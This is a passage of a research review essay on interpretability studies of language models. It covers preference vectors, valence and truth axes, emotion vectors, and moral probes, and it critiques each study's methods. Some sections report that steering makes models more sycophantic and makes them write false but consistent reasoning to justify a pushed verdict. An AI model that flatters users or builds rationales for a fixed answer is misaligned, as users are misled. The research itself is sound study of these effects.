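To test whether Gemma's choices depend on the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues removed its direction from the activation at every token while the model processed each pair of tasks, using the same subtraction as in their repeated-projection experiment. For each pair, they compared the model's most common choice over three runs with its choice when nothing had been removed. The choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs at every layer they tested, including layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same.

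Their explanation is that the model spreads the choice over many directions, so it does not need this one, while a random removal may disrupt some of the others. The first part is plausible, because their repeated projections had already shown that other directions predict utilities on familiar topics almost as well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that redundancy can have this effect in an idealised model, where copying any one of several redundant components from another run can flip a decision although removing any one of them changes nothing.

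Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found a similar imbalance in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to choose a number from 1 to 3 to maximise its points, but added that choosing 3 would cause it pain or that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. They then steered the model along the difference between its average activations for pleasure and for pain. Strong steering one way raised the logit difference between "2" and "3" from 1.25 to 2.19, and strong steering the other way lowered it to −0.31. Removing the direction only lowered it to 1.13.

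Removing a direction can also understate its importance because later parts of the network may compensate, an effect known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this as a general problem for removal experiments.

The second half of Gilg and colleagues' explanation is weaker. If the length of Gemma's activations were spread evenly over all 5,376 dimensions, a random direction would typically hold about 1.4% of it (1/√5376), and removing so little should rarely change a choice. The damage from removing random directions suggests that the activations are far from even and that some of these directions overlap with a few very large components. The preference vector may overlap little with these components. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* rescales every activation entry to vary by the same amount before fitting the probe. Converting the weights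 back to the original scale then shrinks them most for the entries that vary most. If the later probes follow the same procedure, removing the preference vector may take less out of the activation than removing a random direction. Their control matches only the number of directions and their unit length, and a fairer one would match the amount removed.

Removing any one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter, a possibility Gilg and colleagues mention. But removing random directions changed up to a quarter of the choices, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Gilg and colleagues note that removing several directions together would be a stronger test. The example with p and n shows another limit of the experiment, because removing the direction (1, −1) also leaves the sum p + 2n unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma can choose without this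 particular weight vector, but not that it can choose without evaluating the tasks.

### Copying the choice from one prompt to another

Gilg and colleagues also looked for where Gemma holds its choice before it starts to reply. They used patching, copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They took all 4,950 pairs from a set of 100 tasks and ran each pair in both orders. They then saved the activations at the marker that closes the user's message in one order and pasted them into the same position in the other. Copying the activations at all layers flipped the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 usable prompts.

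Copying a single layer flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, but had almost no effect at layers up to 24 or at layer 35. Steering on the task tokens works earlier, at layers 17 to 26. Gilg and colleagues tentatively infer that Gemma evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, then stores its choice at the closing marker, where later layers read it.

The stored choice could refer to a slot ("the second task") or to a particular task ("the limerick"). *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that language models retrieve items from a prompt by content as well as by position, so both are plausible. To separate them, Gilg and colleagues took 200 prompts in which copying flipped the choice about 84% of the time and changed the receiving prompt:

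| Receiving prompt | Choices flipped |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks in the opposite order | 84% |
| Labels changed from A and B to 1 and 2 | 75% |
| Both tasks replaced with unrelated ones | 31% |

The small drop after relabelling shows that the copied state contains more than the answer's letter. Gilg and colleagues attribute the 31% to a positional signal that works regardless of the tasks. They attribute the other 53 percentage points to a task-identity signal, which works only if the preferred task is one of the options.

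That split is doubtful. Gilg and colleagues say that the two signals agree when the receiving prompt still contains the preferred task, but the signals conflict when the order is reversed. Suppose Gemma picks the limerick in both orders, and the limerick comes second in the prompt that supplies the activation. The postal addresses then come second in the receiving prompt, so a positional signal would flip the choice to the addresses, while a task-identity signal would keep it on the limerick. Task identity can cause a flip only when Gemma's original choice depends on the order. The fall from 84% to 31% shows that the tasks' content matters, but it doesn't establish that most of the effect is a stored preference for a particular task.

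Beyond layer 35, probes at the closing marker still predict utilities well, but copying in a different activation there no longer changes which task Gemma picks. By that depth, the information needed for the choice has already passed from the marker to the rest of the network.

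## Do preferences, emotions and judgments of truth share one internal scale?

The preference vector can steer Gemma's choice between two tasks, but it may represent something broader than a preference. The ordinary assistant mostly prefers pleasant, honest tasks, so a probe fitted to its choices could learn a general signal for "good" or "yes". That signal would be just as high for a cheerful headline or a correct sum as for a task the model would choose. Two studies, one starting from opinions and the other from emotions, found general signals of this kind without using choices between tasks.

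### An axis for support and opposition

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues gave 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 48 layers. The model had to state its position on each with a letter (A for support, B for opposition) or a number from 0 to 9. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer.

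They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. An activation's position along a component is its projection, a weighted sum like a probe's score. Unlike probe fitting, this method doesn't use the model's answers, so the first component may be unrelated to them.

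At layer 28, the first component accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and its projections correlated at 0.892 with how strongly the model supported each statement. No other component's correlation reached 0.3. Lu and colleagues chose this layer because the directions from the letter and number formats were most alike there, with a correlation of 0.761.

Part of this result follows from the design. All the prompts in a format share one template and ask for one decision, and the researchers found the direction using 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often. With so much held constant, the answer the model is about to give should be one of the main things that varies between prompts.

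The direction's effects in other tasks are less predictable. Steering along it changed whether the model judged news headlines to be positive or negative, although the direction was found without using headlines. Steering also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", so it does not simply make the model pick the first option.

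Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other tasks. In one, the model classified 80 words as positive or negative. In the other, it classified claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'" as right or wrong. For each task, the researchers projected the model's activations onto that task's own first component and onto the opinion axis. The two sets of projections correlated at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the alphabet claims. The researchers call the shared dimension the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to encode both what is good (valence) and what the model accepts as true (assent).

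"Assent" is the right word because the axis usually follows the model's answer rather than the facts. Gemma-2-9B got only 51% of the alphabet questions right, no better than guessing. Its axis perfectly separated the claims the model called right from those it called wrong (AUC 1.000), but separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of only 0.706. AUC is the chance that a random case from one group scores above a random case from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. Seven of the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested showed this pattern. The exception was the largest, Qwen2.5-72B, whose axis tracked the truth (0.999) better than the model's own answers (0.938).

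Alphabet claims are also an easy case for a single axis, because they are all affirmative. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes fitted to affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and truth took up two dimensions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that the two directions were not opposites. If truth doesn't fit on one axis, preference and truth can't share one completely.

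### Similar scores from different directions

As Gilg and colleagues warned about their probes, two different directions can give nearly identical scores. Let u and v be two directions of length 1, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary along each direction. The correlation between the two sets of projections is:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The similarity of the directions themselves is simply u·v, which doesn't involve Σ, so the two measures can differ greatly.

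Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. Let the directions u and v be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their cosine similarity is −0.28, so they are more than 90 degrees apart. But the activations' projections onto them correlate at (36 − 0.64) / (36 + 0.64), or about 0.97, because the first entry varies much more than the second. On new data where the first entry stays constant, the projections would correlate at −1.

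The word task may work in a similar way. Its 80 words fall into a positive and a negative group, and the valence axis is by definition the direction along which their activations vary most. Any direction that leans moderately toward it will sort the words in almost the same order. When Lu and colleagues compared the directions themselves, the correlations were much lower. The table gives five of their eight models:

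| Model | Valence: projections | Valence: directions | Truth: projections | Truth: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |

These lower figures still show a real overlap, since unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would correlate at close to zero. In Qwen2.5-14B, even the letter and number formats of the same opinion task correlate at only 0.761, so 0.640 for truth is fairly high.

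The steering results also leave open whether the model uses one scale. If the opinion axis and the truth axis have a cosine similarity of 0.64, adding 10 units along the first also adds 6.4 along the second, so steering opinions would change judgments of fact even if the axes were separate but overlapping. It would be more informative to remove the overlap and steer with what remains, as Han and colleagues did with their intrinsic and prompted value vectors.

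### Reasons that follow the answer

Lu and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and steered them toward or away from the correct one. Qwen2.5-14B, when steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first. On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered toward "no" and their shared classification when steered toward "yes".

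Steering also affected open-ended arguments about 30 debatable claims, such as "Aliens have visited Earth." As the steering changed, both the reasons and the conclusion moved from opposition toward support. Another language model still judged many of the arguments sound, meaning factually correct and consistent with the conclusion. It judged 66.7% sound at the strongest steering toward opposition and 36.7% at the strongest steering toward support, probably because the claims included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, and there are more true things to say against those than for them.

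Lu and colleagues call this the subordination of reasoning, meaning that the axis fixes a stance and the model then builds a rationale for it. But there may be a simpler explanation. They add the axis throughout the sequence, so the steering acts on each step of the reasoning as well as on the verdict. A push toward assent should make the model more likely to accept a claim such as "'I' comes before 'h'", whether or not it has settled on a conclusion. Steering away from the truth also produced more cases in which correct reasoning contradicted the final answer, so the reasoning did not always match the stance. Steering only the question, not the reasoning, would show whether an early stance is enough to produce the effect.

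The main results held in all eight models, which came from four developers and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each model had a band of middle layers in which the letter and number formats gave similar directions, with correlations of at least 0.70. Steering shifted both opinions and headline judgments in every model, and steering them away from the truth on factual questions produced more false but consistent reasoning. That effect did not weaken in the larger models. For the alphabet task with written reasoning, the researchers excluded four models that got fewer than 80% of the questions right without steering.

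### Emotion vectors and Claude's preferences

The axis comes from prompts that ask for a verdict, so it could just represent the verdict the model is about to give. Emotion vectors avoid this problem because they come from stories. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues built them for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

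For each emotion, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, with instructions not to name the emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, and none of these steps involved Claude's preferences.

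The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes between prompts. Raising it from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams increased the reading on the "terrified" vector in later layers.

To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from helpful to unsafe, and asked Claude which of two it would prefer. They presented every pair in both orders, 4,032 questions in total, and compared the logits of the letters A and B. They summarised the results as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 400-point lead usually means odds of 10 to 1. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

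In a separate prompt, researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors at the activity's tokens. Readings on the "blissful" vector correlated with the preference Elo scores at 0.71, and readings on the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Each vector therefore accounts for about half of the variation in preferences, although neither was fitted to preference data.

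Sofroniew and colleagues then steered half of the activities and left the rest unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the chess scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well its readings had predicted preferences.

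These 35 vectors are not independent tests. When the researchers applied principal component analysis to the emotion vectors, the first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. "Blissful" and "hostile" therefore differ largely in valence, as will many of the other vectors. The researchers also chose the 35 to include emotions that correlated both positively and negatively with preference, and such a wide spread tends to raise a correlation.

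The vectors might also represent what the activity is like instead of how Claude evaluates it. Defrauding elderly people is a hostile act, so a "hostile" reading could come from the meaning of the words. Similarly, adding the "hostile" vector to "format data into tables" might make the activity seem nastier, and Claude would then avoid it for that reason. The steering was also strong, since the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation and were applied across several middle layers. Gilg and colleagues needed only 6% of the typical length to control Gemma's choices, though they pushed the two tasks in opposite directions.

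Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear), while steering it away from these emotions made it harsher. This resembles the mixture of valence and assent in Qwen. However, a friendly tone and agreement often go together in human writing, so separate signals for the two could have the same effect.

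### What the emotion vectors say about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behavior modelled on those of people influenced by an emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this doesn't imply subjective experience, which their experiments don't address. Human emotions also involve bodily changes, such as in heart rate and hormones, and Claude has no body.

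The emotion vectors are not specific to Claude, since they also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text. In eight prompts where the user's mood differed from the expected tone of the reply, the readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before Claude's answer (0.11). The readings just before the answer predicted the reply's emotional tone well (0.87).

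The researchers looked for an emotional state that persists in the model, much as a person who receives bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They fitted a probe to dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe identified the emotion well above chance in test dialogues of the same kind, but in ordinary documents the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably overfitted. The model may still retrieve a character's emotion from earlier tokens when it is needed.

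A preference belongs to whoever is choosing, but a high "blissful" reading might mean that the activity is blissful for someone else. The preference vector is similarly ambiguous because it partly follows whichever character the model is playing. Both signals may come from the model's general ability to write characters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's base model, before assistant training, had largely the same preferences among the 64 activities as the trained model. The main exception was that the trained model had weaker preferences for misaligned and unsafe activities.

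### True statements and the preference probe

If preferences and judgments of truth share a scale, a probe fitted only to task choices should also separate true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues tested this with about 500 true and 500 false common-sense claims that Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B had both judged correctly three times out of three. They presented each claim both as a request to say it and as an answer already written into the model's reply.

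The probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones on average, with a Cohen's d of about 1.9 on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

A common scale would explain this, but so would an ordinary preference for honesty. Saying something false is a task, and the assistant would presumably rather say something true. Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to task preferences, so it may just be measuring a preference about an unusual kind of task.

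The scores reversed when Gemma played a compulsive liar whose prompt ends with "Accuracy disgusts you." At the end of the user's message, d went from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements scored higher by almost the same margin. Playing Aura, a character who has no preference for lying, reduced the gap but did not reverse it. The liar prompt had a smaller effect on Qwen. The reversal shows that Gemma's probe does not measure truth itself, because the truth of the statements had not changed and Gemma had the relevant factual knowledge.

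The reversal of the probe's scores when the prompt said to lie about everything is weaker evidence that the probe reads the liar's own evaluation. The text-encoder baseline's scores reversed too, so the combination of an instruction to lie and a false statement can apparently be detected from the text alone. The reversal on harmful texts under Damien Kross is a clearer result because the encoder did not share it.

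Both the honest and the lying results are also consistent with a signal for what the model ought to say in the current context. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that such a signal explained their "opposite day" results. They also found that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Several kinds of judgment may therefore share a scale at a given moment, even if the scale's meaning changes during the conversation.

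### One scale or several that overlap

Other evidence for a common scale comes from training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained several models with rewards and punishments in a maze with no emotional content. The direction that distinguished punished attempts aligned with negative emotion concepts, and steering with it made the models report negative states. Doing badly at a goal and feeling bad therefore seem to partly share a representation. *AI Wellbeing* measured what models treat as good or bad for them in several independent ways, and found that the measures agree more in larger models. This agreement is weaker evidence for a common scale, because separate signals could also come to agree as models become more consistent.

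Other experiments found separate signals that a single scale would combine. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B with conversations about a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. The paper compared different moments in the game and found two directions in the model's internal representations. The "value axis" reflects whether the model seems to be on the right track. Steering up along it made the model second-guess itself less on maths problems. The "boundary axis" seems to track how good something is.

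They then had the model pick a word from a list and steered the tokens of one option. Steering up along the boundary axis raised that option's chance of being picked from 37.7% to 44.1%, but steering up along the value axis did not. Confidence in its own progress and liking for an option are therefore different but connected signals in this model. After the researchers trained copies of the model to prefer particular words, such as "keyboard", readings on the value axis were higher when a copy used its preferred word. Copies told to use that word in variable names also wrote code with fewer comments, as the model did when steered up along the value axis.

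Models can also represent agreement and truth along different directions. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the attention heads that matter when a model judges facts with those that matter when it agrees or disagrees with contested opinions. In five models, many of the heads were the same, but the directions they wrote into the residual stream were almost at right angles (absolute cosine similarity below 0.14). This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.640 between their opinion and truth axes. The results may differ because the two studies defined truth differently. Pandey contrasted true statements with false ones, whereas Lu's axis usually follows the model's own verdict. A model could detect errors along one direction and represent the "yes" or "no" it is about to give along another.

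The answer may also depend on the layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that early layers of Qwen3-30B hold a general signal for agreement, while later layers distinguish sincere agreement from sycophantic agreement. Even positivity alone isn't confined to one direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) removed a valence axis from Qwen3-4B's activations, and a refitted probe still separated positive from negative film reviews almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.907 instead of 0.909.

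Gilg and colleagues argue that their probe measures more than the general goodness of a task. If it measured only that, they reason, the active character's utilities would account for its scores, but the scores still resembled the preferences of the character it was fitted on. This shows that the probe measures something else as well, but it could still partly measure general goodness. If there is a kind of goodness that Damien Kross recognises but doesn't want, it would not appear in his utilities at all.

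These results fit several overlapping signals better than a single scale. The directions for opinion, valence and truth are clearly related, but in most models they are far from identical. Steering can also change one kind of judgment without changing another.

Which of these pictures is right affects what it means to call a readout a "value". Lu and colleagues compare their axis to the common-currency theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain converts different rewards into one code so that it can compare them. If language models do the same, what a preference probe reads can reasonably be called a value, but its score doesn't distinguish between kinds of favour. A high score for "the new policy will reduce crime" could mean that the model believes the claim, welcomes it or would happily write an essay about it.

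If preferences, emotions and judgments of truth have separate internal signals, a probe's score mixes them in proportions that depend on the tasks used to fit it. The mixed score predicts the ordinary assistant's choices well because the assistant usually prefers what is also pleasant and honest. It should fail when the signals conflict. For example, a model could have to choose between writing a truthful letter that tells a patient the treatment has failed and a cheerful one that hides it. An honest assistant would choose the truthful letter, but a probe that had mostly learned pleasantness would score the cheerful one higher.

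## Do moral probes read a verdict, or only moral content?

Researchers usually train a moral probe on labels that a person or another language model gave to texts, not on the probed model's own choices. The probe can reproduce those labels almost perfectly and still reveal nothing about whether the probed model would condemn the act in a text.

At least four properties of a text could drive such a probe's score. Each pair of sentences below separates one of them from the others:

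| What the probe could detect | Sentence pair |
|---|---|
| Whether the text is about morality | "Ana wondered whether to report her brother to the police." / "Ana wondered whether to repaint her brother's kitchen." |
| Which moral concern it raises | "The referee punched a player." / "The referee took a bribe from a player." |
| Whether the model judges the act wrong | "Tom told the buyer about the faulty brakes." / "Tom told the buyer nothing about the faulty brakes." |
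| Words that usually accompany wrongdoing | "The medic slashed the choking man's throat open so that he could breathe." / "The medic watched the choking man and finished her coffee." |

In the last pair, violent words describe a rescue and calm words describe a medic letting a man die, so a probe that relied on vocabulary would rank the two acts in the wrong order. Ordinary text rarely separates these properties, because stories about morality tend to describe wrongdoing in words such as "stole" and "betrayed". A probe fitted on such stories can use whichever property is easiest to read.

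### Directions for moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, developed by psychologists including Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberty was added later. Other psychologists argue that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five original foundations in seven base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and in their chat-trained versions.

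They collected about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation, and about 200 more about breaches of ordinary social norms. To find a foundation's direction, they averaged the activations at the last token of its scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrast group, either the other foundations or the social norms. To check the directions on everyday language, they measured how far the activations of Reddit posts, which people had labelled by foundation, lay along each direction.

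In all seven base models, every direction separated posts about its foundation from a social-norm baseline, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the strongest direction (sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B) would rank a post about its foundation above a baseline post 69% of the time, and the weakest 55% of the time. The directions carry information about their foundations, but most would classify everyday text poorly.

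A base model has only learned to predict text, so Yu and colleagues conclude that these directions arise in pretraining. Chat training then strengthened some and weakened others, depending on the model family. The separation for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, while the separation shrank for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

They also steered the models during a questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost in proportion to the steering strength, and fell when they steered the other way. In four models, they also steered with the ten sparse-autoencoder features that best matched each direction, and the effect was larger in 17 of 20 combinations. Steering also shifted answers about general values and political ideology, roughly as psychologists would expect from the links between these traits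 in people.

The directions therefore affect answers, but these tests provide little evidence about verdicts. Both sides of the social-norm contrast describe violations, so the contrast captures what kind of wrong an act is more than whether it is wrong. The questionnaire has a similar limitation, because a model that attended more to suffering would score higher on care even if it condemned the same acts as before. A more informative test would steer along the care direction while the model judges two versions of one act, such as Tom's disclosure and his silence.

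Yu and colleagues interpret the separate directions as evidence that morality has several foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. The directions can't settle this, because contrasting each foundation with the others subtracts whatever all five share. This method would yield five different directions even if the model also had a strong common axis for wrongdoing.

### What the foundations have in common

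Comparing each foundation with neutral text preserves what the foundations have in common. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) did this with six linear probes, one for each foundation, including liberty, on three base models from the research institute Ai2 with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate sentences about its foundation from paired neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

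All six probes reached 100% accuracy on test sentences at some layer, and were close to 100% at the first layer. Each probe had only 16 test sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The high accuracy at the first layer suggests that individual words reveal much of the answer, as with the preference probes at early layers.

Reblitz-Richardson bases the main argument on the angles between the six weight vectors. Their cosine similarities would be near 1 if the model had a single detector for moral text, and near 0 if it had six unrelated detectors. At a middle layer of the smallest model, the similarities averaged 0.26 and were all positive. If each vector consists of a common part and an independent part, the common part makes up about a quarter of its squared length.

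Some of this similarity could be an artefact of comparing loaded text with neutral text. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for each concept by subtracting the same neutral average n from that concept's average activation. The directions for two concepts, m₁ − n and m₂ − n, then both contain −n. If m₁, m₂ and n are equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between the two directions is exactly 0.5, even if the concepts are unrelated. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in this way, and their average similarity was 0.53.

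Giving each concept its own matched neutral examples removes the artefact. Six non-moral probes built the same way as the moral ones, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, had an average similarity of 0.013, about a twentieth of the average for the moral probes. The moral directions therefore share something that does not come from the method alone.

The moral probes may share something other than morality. Moral sentences are often emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that a control for emotional charge is still missing. The non-moral set is also a weak comparison, because tense and sentiment are unrelated, whereas care and fairness are both moral concepts. Probes for six kinds of illness might share as much as the six moral probes do.

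Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people together, form another. The angles did not show this grouping. However, six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold with any data. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory places in different groups.

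The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to estimate them. Reblitz-Richardson estimated them again in the largest model from 30 vignettes that psychologists had validated. The new direction for care had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the original, and across the six foundations the similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. Five vignettes per foundation give noisy estimates, which explains some of the mismatch. Even so, the directions are far from being fixed representations of moral concepts that any good set of examples would reveal.

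### Does the model represent the tension in a dilemma?

Reblitz-Richardson also fitted probes to dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each of the 15 pairs of foundations had 20 such dilemmas, and a separate probe for each pair learned to distinguish them from matched neutral texts.

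If a dilemma is just the sum of its parts, its direction w should lie in the plane that contains the directions of its two foundations. With w scaled to length 1, the share of it that lies in the plane is:

S = ‖projection of w onto the plane‖²

S is 1 if w lies entirely in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The average over the 15 pairs was 0.118 at each pair's best layer, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.25 with each of the two foundations. Planes from unrelated foundations gave 0.044, and random directions gave 0.001. Dilemma directions therefore reflect their own foundations, but about 88% of their squared length lies outside the plane. The two foundations contributed almost equally to the overlap.

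Reblitz-Richardson concludes from this balance and the large remainder that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". Neither observation supports a conclusion that strong. We would expect the balance whether or not the model had reached a verdict, because to understand the sentence about the nurse, a model has to represent both the patient's pain and the hospital's rules, however firmly it sides with one of them. Even if a verdict did shift the activations toward the side the model favored, the shifts could cancel out in a probe fitted on 16 dilemmas if the model favored care in some and authority in others.

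The remainder could also simply reflect writing style, because the single-foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are small narratives. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped all 21 directions by similarity, the foundations and the dilemmas formed separate clusters, but they no longer did when only the moral part of each direction was kept. The paper attributes the separation to style, yet elsewhere suggests that the remainder encodes trade-offs and tension. Large remainders also occur without any conflict, since two directions for the same foundation from different texts shared at most about 4% of their squared length (0.21²). Narratives in which both foundations favour the same act would be a useful control, because they would keep the style and remove the conflict.

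The activations may also have contained no verdict because the model wasn't asked for one. Reblitz-Richardson averaged them over all the tokens of each text, with no question after it. To test for a verdict, researchers would have to record which side of a dilemma the model chooses, train a probe to predict that choice, and check whether the probe works on activations from before the model has to answer.

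### Which ethical theory does a reasoning step use?

Models often write out their reasons before a moral judgment, and those reasons can draw on different ethical theories. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about everyday moral scenarios in four written steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divides 100 points for each step among five theories:

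- Kantian deontology, which asks whether an act respects duties
- act utilitarianism, which asks whether it has the best consequences
- virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do
- contractualism, which asks whether everyone affected could accept the principle behind it
- contractarianism, which asks what self-interested people would agree to

A linear probe uses the activation at the last token of the step to predict how the points are divided. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted divisions, which is 0 when they match and grows as they move apart. Because the third step tends to be the most utilitarian, the main control predicts the average division from the step number alone.

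| Prediction | Error for Llama | Error for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Equal points for every theory | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Average division for the step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe at the best layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Best probe transferred from the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The probe outperforms the step-average baseline by about 22% for Llama and 17% for Qwen. It correctly identified the theory with the most points in 43% of first steps, rising to 63% of fourth steps for Llama and 67% for Qwen. Guessing at random among the five theories would be correct 20% of the time, though always choosing the most common theory at each step would do better. A probe transferred between the two models does worse than the step average, so the readout is specific to each model.

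The information is available over much of the network. Performance was best at layer 63 of 81 for Llama and layer 17 of 81 for Qwen, but 26 of Llama's layers and 14 of Qwen's performed almost as well, while the fit broke down at 23 of Qwen's late layers. The positions of the best layers are therefore little evidence that the two models select a theory at very different depths.

The labels are less definite than they seem. On average, the leading theory received only 36 of the 100 points. The scorer's divisions had a cosine similarity of 0.859 with those of human annotators, but this measure tends to be high when points are spread widely. For example, a step scored 36, 16, 16, 16 and 16 has a similarity of 0.93 with an even division, which favors no theory.

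The probe also reads the activation just after the model has written the step that GPT-OSS-120B scored. If that step says to weigh the harms to everyone, its wording is already utilitarian, and the probe may only be detecting that wording. A text-encoder baseline would show how well the words alone predict the score. Even a perfect readout of the theory would not be enough to determine the verdict, because two utilitarian steps can reach opposite conclusions if they rely on different estimates of the consequences.

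### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues studied the verdict more directly, with a design that separates it from both moral subject matter and the wording of the question. They tested 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and asked which attention heads produce the model's answer when it completes a phrase such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". They scored the answer as the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "right" and "acceptable", minus the total probability of 14 negative words, such as "wrong".

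As with the unfinished sentence about stealing medicine, a head that affects this score could be responding to moral content, to any norm of conduct, or to the word "morally". To find candidate heads, Liga and colleagues used 73 moral minimal pairs, phrases that differ in a few words and call for opposite judgments. They ran the model on the worse phrase in each pair, replaced one head's output with its output on the better phrase, and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this with 32 descriptive control pairs, such as the weather in Paris in summer and in winter. In each model, they kept the ten heads whose effect on the moral pairs most exceeded their effect on the controls.

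In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the controls, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. This difference did not establish a moral circuit, because the controls also ended differently, in phrases such as "is typically", and had different answer words. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that had the same ending and answer words, the average effects were almost equal (a ratio of 1.03).

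They therefore measured each head's share of the total effect on a pair. Suppose three heads have effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on a moral pair, and 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005 on a pair about manners. Every head has twice the effect on the moral pair, but the shares are 60%, 30% and 10% for both pairs, so no head is specialised for morality.

### The new test pairs

Having used the 73 pairs to choose the heads, Liga and colleagues needed new ones to test them. They wrote these, and five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study rated 242 of them. The annotators said which version was better, whether anyone's conduct was at issue, and how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. The 227 pairs on which they agreed sufficiently became the test set:

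| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
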